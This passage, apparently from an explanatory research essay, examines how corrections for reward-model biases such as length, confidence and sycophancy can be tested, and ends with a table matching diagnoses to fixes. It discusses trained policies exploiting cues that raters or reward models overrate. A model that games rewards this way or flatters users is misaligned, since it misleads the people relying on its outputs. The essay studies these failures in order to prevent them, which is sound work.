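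Tests based only on which answer scores higher also miss changes in the scale of the scores. If a correction halves every score, the reward model ranks all answers exactly as before, but the penalty for drifting from the starting model doubles relative to the reward, so training will produce a different policy.

A length correction by Huang and colleagues shows the problem in practice. It estimates a smooth curve for how scores vary with length and subtracts it. When Lamparth and colleagues applied this to five reward models, the average correlation between score and length across all answers fell from 0.316 to 0.037. But best-of-*N* selection compares answers to the same prompt, and among those the average size of the correlation rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116. The accuracy of one reward model's choices on mathematics problems fell from 71.5 to 67.9 per cent. The edit by Fein and colleagues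 did better on both counts, although it made the same reward model's choices worse on general prompts. Three researchers worked on both papers, so a comparison by another group would be useful.

### What developers would have to measure

Lamparth and colleagues ask developers to use the corrected reward before judging it, either to select the best of many answers or to train a policy briefly. Developers should then report how the outputs changed in length, confidence and sycophancy, along with a measure of quality that does not share the reward model's standards. They should also report how much the spread of scores changed, and repeat the process with at least two starting models from different families, because the same correction may succeed with one and fail with another.

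The researchers recommend trying weaker versions of the correction if quality falls. If a weaker version improves quality, the full correction was too strong. If no version improves quality, the correction has probably removed something informative, as deleting the cue does in world A.

One review of 30 published methods for correcting reward biases found that none reported enough to show that it had worked. Quality fell in at least one setting for five methods, including the edit by Fein and colleagues. Twelve reported better outputs but did not measure the other cues, and the remaining thirteen gave too little evidence to classify. The methods may still work, however. One of the twelve added training comparisons between an answer to the prompt and answers to other prompts, which stops a reward model from relying on features unrelated to the question. This method raised a length-controlled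 win rate from 33.5 to 52.5 per cent with shorter answers, a large gain even if some other cue grew as well.

No list of measured cues will be complete. A developer who tracks only length, confidence and sycophancy can rule out a shift towards those three, but would not have noticed the goblins.

### Fixing a bias without knowing its origin

Much of this evidence suggests that developers can correct for raters' preference for outputs that are not better without knowing what causes it. Shapira and colleagues calculate their penalty from scores alone, and the tests that Lamparth and colleagues recommend measure only what happened to the outputs. With a good independent measure of quality, a developer can try several corrections and keep whichever works best.

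That works where a program can check the answers, but ratings matter most where it can't. If raters there prefer the old policy to the corrected one, the correction may have removed useful content or merely something they enjoyed, and the ratings would be the same either way. To tell which, the developer has to know whether the cue is informative. The validity test can show that without any theory of why raters like the cue, so the cue's validity matters more than the origin of its appeal when judging a single correction.

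The origin of a preference matters more when the developer plans the next batch of ratings. If raters like a cue for its own sake, they will reward it again, and the developer will have to correct every new reward model. If they took the cue as evidence of quality, better information will improve their ratings and also protect against cues that nobody has thought to correct. A developer can find out which kind of raters it has with relatively few judgements. The experiment on padding proposed earlier would take about 1,200, while InstructGPT's reward model alone used comparisons for 33,000 prompts.

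The table sets out what to do after each diagnosis, including the case where people do not share the reward model's preference.

| Diagnosis | Fix | Sign that it has failed | What to measure next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference | Give raters reliable information about quality, and collect new ratings of the current policy's outputs | The cue still raises ratings among raters who believe the information | Raters' estimates of quality, separately from their preferences |
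| Distortion | Check quality without relying on raters' impressions, and hide or equalise the cue | Raters still overrate answers with the cue, or can no longer recognise better answers once it is hidden | Ratings of the same content with and without the cue, compared with checked quality |
| Liking | Remove the cue from the reward, or use raters whom it does not please | Quality falls, or another cue grows | Correctness, length, confidence and agreement in the new policy's outputs, at several strengths of correction |
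| Preference found only in the reward model | Change its training data or edit it directly | The preference survives or reverses in pairs that differ only in the cue | Scores on new altered pairs, then the outputs of a policy trained on the corrected reward |
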